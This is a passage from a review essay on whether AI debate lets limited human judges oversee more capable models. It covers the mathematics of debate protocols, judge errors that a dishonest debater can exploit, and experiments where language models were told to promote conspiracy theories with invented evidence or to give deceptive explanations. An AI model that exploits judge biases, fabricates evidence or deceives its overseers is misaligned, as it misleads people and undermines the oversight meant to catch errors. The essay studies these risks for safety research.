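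*ρ* = min Σ *tᵢ*, subject to Σ_{*i* in *B*} *tᵢ* ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*

He then picks claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. *ρ* is about 3.9 for the 66 papers, where each weight is 1/17, and 50 for the 50 papers.

With *d* levels, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of exposing a false claim in each run. If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, 293 runs give him a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not which of them are wrong.

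Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, because any such protocol needs a number of checks at least proportional to *ρ*^*d*. In the addition example, both halves must be right at each of the ten levels, so *ρ* is 2 and *ρ*^*d* is 1,024. If Bob could not add, he would not reduce the number of checks the judge has to make.

All of these methods also assume that correct answers to the smaller questions settle the larger one. But sixty-six papers would not justify a claim if they all relied on the same biased data. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail on open-ended research because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

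### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has checked each small step without error. Human judges make errors, and how much a majority vote reduces them depends on whether the judges err independently. Suppose five judges each err on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, at least three err on the same question, making the majority wrong, about 0.9% of the time. If all five err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If they share half of their errors and make the rest independently, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 5%.

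Even small random errors matter when a protocol needs many runs. Suppose the judge errs on 1% of final checks, and Alice loses if the judge marks an answer false in any of the 293 runs. An honest Alice would then lose about 95% of the time. If five independent judges decide every check by majority vote, she would lose only about 0.3% of the time. Random error is therefore manageable as long as the protocol includes the extra checks.

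A systematic error is worse, because a speaker can exploit it. A judge who always reads a handwritten 1 as a 7 would misread only a few entries on most lists, but Alice needs only one of them to inflate her total. Even if Bob points the judge to the number she misreported, the judge will still rule for her.

UK AISI makes the same distinction by modelling the human judge as a source of random answers to each question. Asking the same question often enough removes the noise. If the most common answer is wrong, showing that the method is safe requires a separate assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the argument a developer would need to make for a system trained by debate. Its main concern is also systematic errors, such as errors caused by appeals to bias or emotion. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but the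 results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. The sketch leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also argue that a jury must be reliable on every claim a dishonest speaker could steer it towards, which is much harder to test than its average accuracy. Diversity may be difficult to achieve with language models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries of models did not clearly beat the best single judge, because the models tended to be wrong in the same places.

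### Speakers who must learn what the judge accepts

The theorems show that an honest winning strategy exists, but a model still has to find it through training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance. In each round the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. For some problems, debaters can learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but not if they try to defeat each other. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that teach them the most about the judge.

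This complicates the opponent version of the assumption, because the rivalry that protects the judge can also prevent the speakers from learning. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that if speakers are rewarded for cooperating, they may collaborate at the expense of accuracy.

Lechner and colleagues also examined wrong verdicts during training. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, it can limit the mistakes caused by *k* wrong labels to slightly more than *k* in the long run. In debate, for every constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems that a learner could master with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could cause errors in a much larger share of them. This is a worst case in which the wrong verdicts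 may fall wherever they do most harm. According to the safety case sketch, random errors should average out over training, which is compatible with this result only if the errors really are random.

### What the judge has to be able to do

The judge in these results can be far less intelligent than the speakers, but must be able to check any small step on which a debate might end and recognise when a set of smaller claims would settle a larger one. The judge can make mistakes on either task only if repetition or a varied jury can remove them. A clerk who adds reliably meets this standard for the list of 1,024 numbers. A statistician who always trusts a certain kind of flawed study does not meet it for a debate that can end on such a study, however brilliant they are at everything else.

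The theory therefore supports a threshold version of the assumption. The threshold is for reliability on particular kinds of steps, so the same judge may be above it in arithmetic and below it in medicine. A judge above the threshold also needs either an opponent who can find the flaw or an argument robust enough for random checks. Some questions may not break down into checkable steps at all. The safety case sketch gives the example of truths that can be known only through rules of thumb learned from a great many cases. An experienced doctor may correctly recognise a rare disease at a glance without being able to give any step that someone else could check.

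## True and false claims argued to the public

Unlike the idealised judges of economics and computer science, ordinary people make mistakes, seldom check what they hear and often don't know what the speaker wants. Several recent experiments directly compare how persuasive true and false claims are to ordinary people. The same speaker, usually a language model, argues for true positions in some conversations and false ones in others.

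### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then exchanged text messages with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. Arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth, since an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

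The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment. Given the margins of error, the average advantage of truth could be at most about one point in the first experiment and under four in the second.

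The third experiment told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The fourth went back to allowing invention and used four newer models, three of which appear here:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
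| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points. Truth had a large advantage with this model only because of how the model behaved, not because listeners were better at spotting falsehoods.

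Participants had no warning from their own impressions of the arguments or the model. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more information that was new to them. They considered the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

### Large changes, corrections and sharing

Arguing for the truth worked better in three respects that the averages don't show. One is that, in the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promoting a theory convinced many people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it more fully. This advantage matters little if a judge has to give a yes-or-no verdict, because the participants began near the middle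 of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict.

False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the model promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the debunking persisted. This supports the opponent version of the assumption, since rebuttal reversed the effect of the false case but not that of the true one. However, the correcting model had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions, which a real opponent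 might lack.

Debunking and promoting a theory differed most in their effect on what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted the theory, the share willing to publish a supportive post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically clear. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that may be false than about privately believing it. However, the posts were hypothetical, so participants weren't risking their reputations.

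### Telling the speaker to be accurate

The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not try to argue for the theory. In these conversations, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

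Like Milgrom's salesman, a model that follows this instruction can conceal facts but not invent them. The participants, though, lacked the scepticism of Milgrom's buyer, and the model could still mislead them by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true statements side by side to imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering. When the model promoted the theory in the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation. Checking each claim separately would therefore have missed much of the deception.

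The instruction also works only if the speaker obeys it, so it can't protect a judge from a model that has learned to win by any means.

### Quiz takers with money at stake

Participants in the conspiracy experiments lost nothing by being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by succeeding, chatted with them and tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

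Quiz takers answering alone were right 70.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, depending on which side they argued. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for nearly twice as often when that answer was right as when it was wrong, but this does not mean true claims were more persuasive, because people already tended to choose right answers on their own.

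Accuracy has more room to fall from 70% than to rise, so the odds of a right answer give a fairer comparison. People answering alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Truthful persuasion by Claude roughly doubled this ratio, to 4.7, and deceptive persuasion roughly halved it, to 1.2. By this measure, truth and falsehood were about equally persuasive. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5, so deception had the larger effect even when measured in odds.

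An advantage for truth emerged as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last, while its success in arguing for right answers did not clearly decline. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. They seem to have learned something about Claude from recognizing that it was wrong.

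### An adviser who is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always contradicted the participant.

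Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often a language-model adviser changed participants' minds on the fifth question.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
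| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied much less on an adviser who had always been wrong when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no clear difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row was not statistically significant. Both advisers were arguing for a wrong answer at that point, so the gap measures trust rather than a truth advantage.

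Participants were slow to lose trust in their advisers, even with feedback. Unsure participants who had seen their adviser get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still accepted its next answer. They could not tell whether the adviser was making mistakes or trying to mislead them. Feedback mostly reduced trust, because people trusted the models from the start. In the fourth experiment, the language model GPT-5 changed people's minds in 83% of its first disagreements with them, compared with 50% for human advisers.

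People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. On the first four questions of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48% of the false ones. Rejecting several false answers did not make them warier of the adviser on the fifth question. By contrast, Liu and colleagues observed growing resistance, perhaps because their participants had twice as many questions and earned money for accuracy.

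### When confidence protects the truth

An adviser that has always been right may persuade people because of its record rather than because its current answer is true. To separate these effects, Jones and colleagues pooled the first and fifth conversations from their experiments, using only cases in which the adviser's record was unrelated to the truth of its current answer. Language models won 81% of these disagreements when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. On the fifth question alone, the figures were 81% and 78%, not clearly different.

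True corrections had a larger advantage over false ones when participants had been more confident. In the statistical model fitted to these results, people who were 50% confident accepted true corrections 83% of the time and false ones 82% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures were 77% and 60%. The signal-detection measure *d′* rose from about 0.04 to about 0.49, which is still poor discrimination.

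Confidence is also a weak guide to competence. When participants were at least 90% confident, their answers were wrong 45% of the time. If an adviser argued against 100 such answers, 55 right and 45 wrong, the acceptance rates for 90% confidence imply that participants would abandon 33 of the right answers and correct about 35 of the wrong ones, leaving 57 right. They would accept arguments for the truth 17 percentage points more often than arguments for a falsehood, but end up hardly more accurate, because the adviser would be arguing for a falsehood in 55 of the 100 cases.

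True answers seem to have had an advantage because of the conversation itself. In the third experiment, some participants saw only the message "The correct answer is" followed by an answer. Those who got no feedback accepted 25% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 32% of the false ones. Having to explain and defend an answer apparently exposed weaknesses that the bare answer did not.

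The language models acting as advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and reaches half its tenth-day size on day nine. Advisers who had to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. Without the conversations that ended in a concession, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained.

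Better speakers may not make this mistake. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth used GPT-5, which conceded in none of its 702 conversations, although that experiment also left out some of the hardest answers to defend. On the fifth question of that experiment, GPT-5 won 78% of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisers won 65% and 33%, and most of that gap came from cases where they had to argue against their own initial answer.

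For language models, the effect of a claim being true also could not be separated from the effect of it matching the model's own answer. The models may simply argue better for their own answers, in which case falsehood could have the advantage on questions they get wrong. Listeners who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

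### Persuasion through quantity

Some evidence on why false positions are so easy to argue for comes from research on political persuasion, where the positions are neither true nor false but the supporting claims can be checked. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

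The most persuasive of the eight strategies given to the models was supplying facts and evidence, which was 27% more effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies based on the listener's moral values or on extended listening did worse than that simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model trained on earlier conversations chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. Researchers in scalable oversight worry about this kind of search for winning arguments. The table compares this method with three other changes.

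| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

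The last row suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasion and not its cause, since making up more information did not make the model more persuasive. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. A listener therefore heard between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate ones. A developer who selects only for persuasiveness can end up with a less truthful model without intending to reward lies.

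### Beating expert speakers

If quantity matters this much, a fast speaker should be more persuasive than a skilled one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They changed listeners' attitudes by 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, and the AI systems changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

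Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In another group, the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, so that it sent about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

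The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness between groups of speakers, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This comparison rests on only 13 group averages, and speakers who make more claims also tend to make more accurate ones. Listeners' impressions are more direct evidence. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (correlation 0.05) to how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had "lied or made things up".

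### Why quantity works for either side

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Under all three explanations, a false claim can persuade if it sounds true to someone who cannot check it during the conversation.

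A simple calculation illustrates the first explanation. Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident in the speaker's position, and each claim raises the odds in its favour by 2%. The listener will be 56% confident after 12 claims and 68% confident after 37. But if the speaker could have produced just as many plausible claims for the opposite position, the list is no evidence and the listener should have stayed at 50%. The listener has made the same mistake as someone who treats three facts chosen by an interested speaker as a random sample.

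A long list also limits the damage to a speaker who is caught in a false claim. A listener who recognises one false claim out of 37 can discard it and keep the other 36. The speaker loses much more if the error makes the listener doubt the rest, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback did not respond this way even after rejecting several of an adviser's answers.

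The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, however. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, the average number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, yet promoting a conspiracy theory became much less effective. True evidence for a false theory is less persuasive than invented evidence. Style may also matter. Liu and colleagues attributed part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", though in the 2026 comparison with expert speakers the AI systems used such words less often than people did.

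### Short conversations with strangers

In all these experiments, the judges were laypeople with little time. The typical conversation lasted about a minute in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, five to ten minutes in the conspiracy experiments, and 14 minutes in the comparison with expert speakers. The quiz takers and the participants who discussed reasoning questions were not allowed to look anything up, so they lacked access to evidence as well as expertise. A judge with an hour and a search engine might do considerably better.

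Researchers chose conspiracy theories that people were unsure about and reasoning questions that people answered little better than by guessing. This left speakers room to persuade in either direction, but it also meant that listeners knew few facts that could contradict a false argument. Overseers may often be in the same position when they judge the work of a more capable system.

Belief changes from a single conversation mostly fade. Five to ten months later, the effect of the political conversations with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of those with humans was no longer detectable. The experiments that compared true and false positions measured beliefs only on the same day, so they cannot show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones.

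## Whether ability, effort and knowledge protect a listener

The averages from those conversations combine listeners who differed in how hard they thought and how much they knew. Psychologists have studied these parts of judge competence one at a time, mostly using written or recorded messages from human speakers. Some protect a listener much better than others, and each helps only under certain conditions.

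### Effort

The best-known account of effort in persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Elaboration means thinking about the issue and the arguments. Listeners who are willing and able to do this take the "central route" and respond to the arguments themselves. Others take the "peripheral route" and respond to simple cues such as the speaker's credentials.

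Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 University of Missouri students. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The researchers told some students that the requirement might start the next year, when it would affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. They attributed the recording either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

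The recording also came in two versions, each with eight arguments. The strong version cited statistics, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The table shows how many standard deviations each change raised agreement by.

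| When the exam might start | Strong arguments instead of weak ones | Expert source instead of high-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| In ten years | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Students who expected to take the exam responded to the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source. The first group did not remember more of the arguments, so they seem to have evaluated them more carefully rather than just listened more closely.

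Persuasion also depends on what the listener has at stake. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined 38 studies and distinguished three kinds of stake. The next table shows how having more at stake changed persuasion, again in standard deviations.

| What is at stake for the listener | Effect on persuasion by strong arguments | Effect on persuasion by weak arguments |
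|---|---|---|
| A practical outcome | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| An important personal value | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| The impression they will make on others | −0.17 | −0.17 |

Only practical stakes made listeners more open to strong arguments and more resistant to weak ones, although the results for weak arguments varied a lot between studies. Listeners concerned about the impression they would make became slightly harder to persuade, whether the argument was strong or weak. In signal detection terms, they seem to have raised their threshold for accepting an argument without getting better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Listeners whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of argument, but weak ones more.

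### What made the strong arguments strong

The researchers in these experiments chose strong and weak arguments by trying them out on other students, not by judging their logic or accuracy. They called an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produced mostly objections. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence that effort helps listeners find the truth than they seem. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objected that this method defines quality by persuasive effect. In an earlier book he had compared the main finding to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. The 1995 paper quotes Petty and Cacioppo's admission that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious."

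O'Keefe conceded that the strong messages look better argued, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) confirmed this. Two judges assessed 18 of the original arguments using a checklist from argumentation theory, with questions such as whether an effect might have another cause. They identified a weakness in 25% of their answers about the weak arguments and 3% of their answers about the strong ones.

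But the arguments also differed in how attractive their promises were. Students prefer higher starting salaries to greater anxiety, however good the evidence for either. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated the probability that a proposal will have some effect from the desirability of that effect. They asked participants to rate the original arguments on both. The strong and weak sets differed only in desirability, but a judge looking for the truth needs to assess probability.

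The 2002 study kept the promised benefits the same and changed only the evidence for them. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that a new oral exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher salaries. In the weak version, grades had risen at a university that had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, which could explain the rise. A teacher endorsed the teaching instead of the education ministry, and the salary figures came from a hotel and catering school instead of two universities.

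These flaws made no detectable difference to students' attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed anything but a very large effect. The students' written thoughts about the message are more telling, because only two of the 302 positive or negative ones mentioned the flaws. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken also varied the two qualities separately and found that more desirable effects made a text more persuasive.

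Better evidence would still not have shown the Missouri students whether the claims were true, because they could not check the statistics they heard and a dishonest speaker could have made up the same ones. Effort helps a listener notice that an argument has no data, but not that its data are false.

O'Keefe also argued that it can be rational to save effort by trusting an expert, because nobody can examine every question closely. That trust works when the expert has no reason to mislead, but it doesn't protect a listener when the expert is the speaker whose honesty is in doubt.

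### Reasoning skill

Some researchers suspect that skilled reasoners are simply better at defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Some saw these results for a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25% |
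| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants did not see the last column. The percentages show that people who used the cream did worse, although the 223 recoveries suggest that it works. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In half the tables, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the data supported the opposite conclusion.

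People who scored well on a test of numeracy did better on the skin cream question. Their skill helped on the handgun question mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. The gap was about 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people accept the tempting answer unless they dislike it, in which case they do the arithmetic.

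Results from later studies are mixed on whether numeracy widens the gap. Nurse and Grant (2020) found a similar pattern among Australians interpreting data about climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that skill generally makes people more biased, although skill may fail to remove a bias.

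Pennycook and Rand (2019) reported more encouraging results in *Lazy, Not Biased*. In two studies with 3,446 participants, people who did well on the cognitive reflection test were better at telling true news headlines from false ones, including headlines that favoured their own party. The test's questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

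That association was modest and might reflect something else about good reasoners, such as how much news they read. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) therefore varied how much people could think. Participants first judged headlines under time pressure while remembering a pattern, then judged them again without either constraint. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, so the extra thought helped them tell true from false rather than just making them more sceptical.

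However, nobody was defending the headlines, and a reader could reject many of the false ones just by considering whether they were plausible. The handgun table was harder because its numbers were real, and only a calculation could correct the misleading impression they gave.

### Knowledge

People can know a fact and still fail to use it. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) studied the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable if one has seen it before. In two small experiments, students read statements and rated how interesting they were. Some were false, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The students then rated the truth of these statements and some new ones on a six-point scale.

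Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who showed on a later quiz that they knew the right answer. The increase was only a fraction of a point, but it came from a single earlier reading, without any argument. This is probably because a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth instead of searching their memory.

Asking people to search their memory seems to stop repetition from making falsehoods more believable. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh asked some participants to rate how true each statement was, instead of how interesting, when they first read it. This protected participants only when they knew the relevant fact. Judges who evaluate each claim when they first hear it therefore have an advantage over people scrolling through the news.

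### Telling whether a speaker is lying

A listener who cannot assess a claim might try to assess the speaker. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, which gives a *d′* of about 0.20 and a bias towards belief.

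Listeners hardly differ in their ability to detect lies. In a second meta-analysis, of 247 samples, Bond and DePaulo (2008) corrected for chance differences in scores and found that the remaining differences in ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Listeners differed more in how ready they were to believe people. Their verdicts depended most on how credible the speaker seemed, whether or not the speaker was lying. A developer who trains a model to win approval can make it seem more credible.

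Professional experience adds little to people's skill at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists averaged 55.5% accuracy across the combined studies, compared with 54.2% for students and other members of the public. Most of these studies used strangers telling lies of little consequence, so officers might do better with suspects they know. But officers rarely find out for certain when they have believed a liar, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

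Evidence makes a much larger difference than experience. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 Swedish police trainees interview mock suspects, half of whom were guilty of a staged theft. All had the case file, but half had been trained to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, then check that account against the file. The trained half judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained half. Training worked by teaching them to draw out contradictions they could check, rather than by making them better at reading people.

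### Explanations from a deceptive AI

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) examined several of these factors together. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

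A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

This doesn't prove that falsehood is intrinsically more persuasive. Participants' first ratings were presumably somewhat accurate, so an honest explanation had less room to change them than a deceptive one did. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point but up by three. The quiz experiments had the same problem.

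Cognitive reflection did not clearly protect participants, whether or not the wrong verdicts came with explanations. This analysis was exploratory and used only three test questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result contrasts with Pennycook and Rand's findings about headlines on their own. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may stop reflecting once an apparent fact-checker has given a verdict, or that the explanation may contain new facts they cannot assess.

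*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reported in more detail on prior knowledge. When the AI gave honest verdicts without explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it gave deceptive explanations, these people believed false headlines slightly more than others did. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's response, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. The result is a reason to be wary of people's confidence in their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that real knowledge makes them easier to deceive.

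Participants did respond to logic, believing false headlines 0.35 points less after logically invalid explanations than after valid ones. The researchers classed an explanation as valid if its reasons would establish the verdict if they were true. One invalid explanation was that a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" was true because the organisation was planning a bus tour with a different name. Readers may have noticed such flaws because the explanations were only a sentence or two long, whereas the Nijmegen students missed flaws of this kind in a longer text.

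Explanations can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions.

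No style of explanation made decisions more accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones, but explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Extremely persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide without improving their accuracy, so time spent is a poor measure of useful effort.

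### The case that people are not gullible

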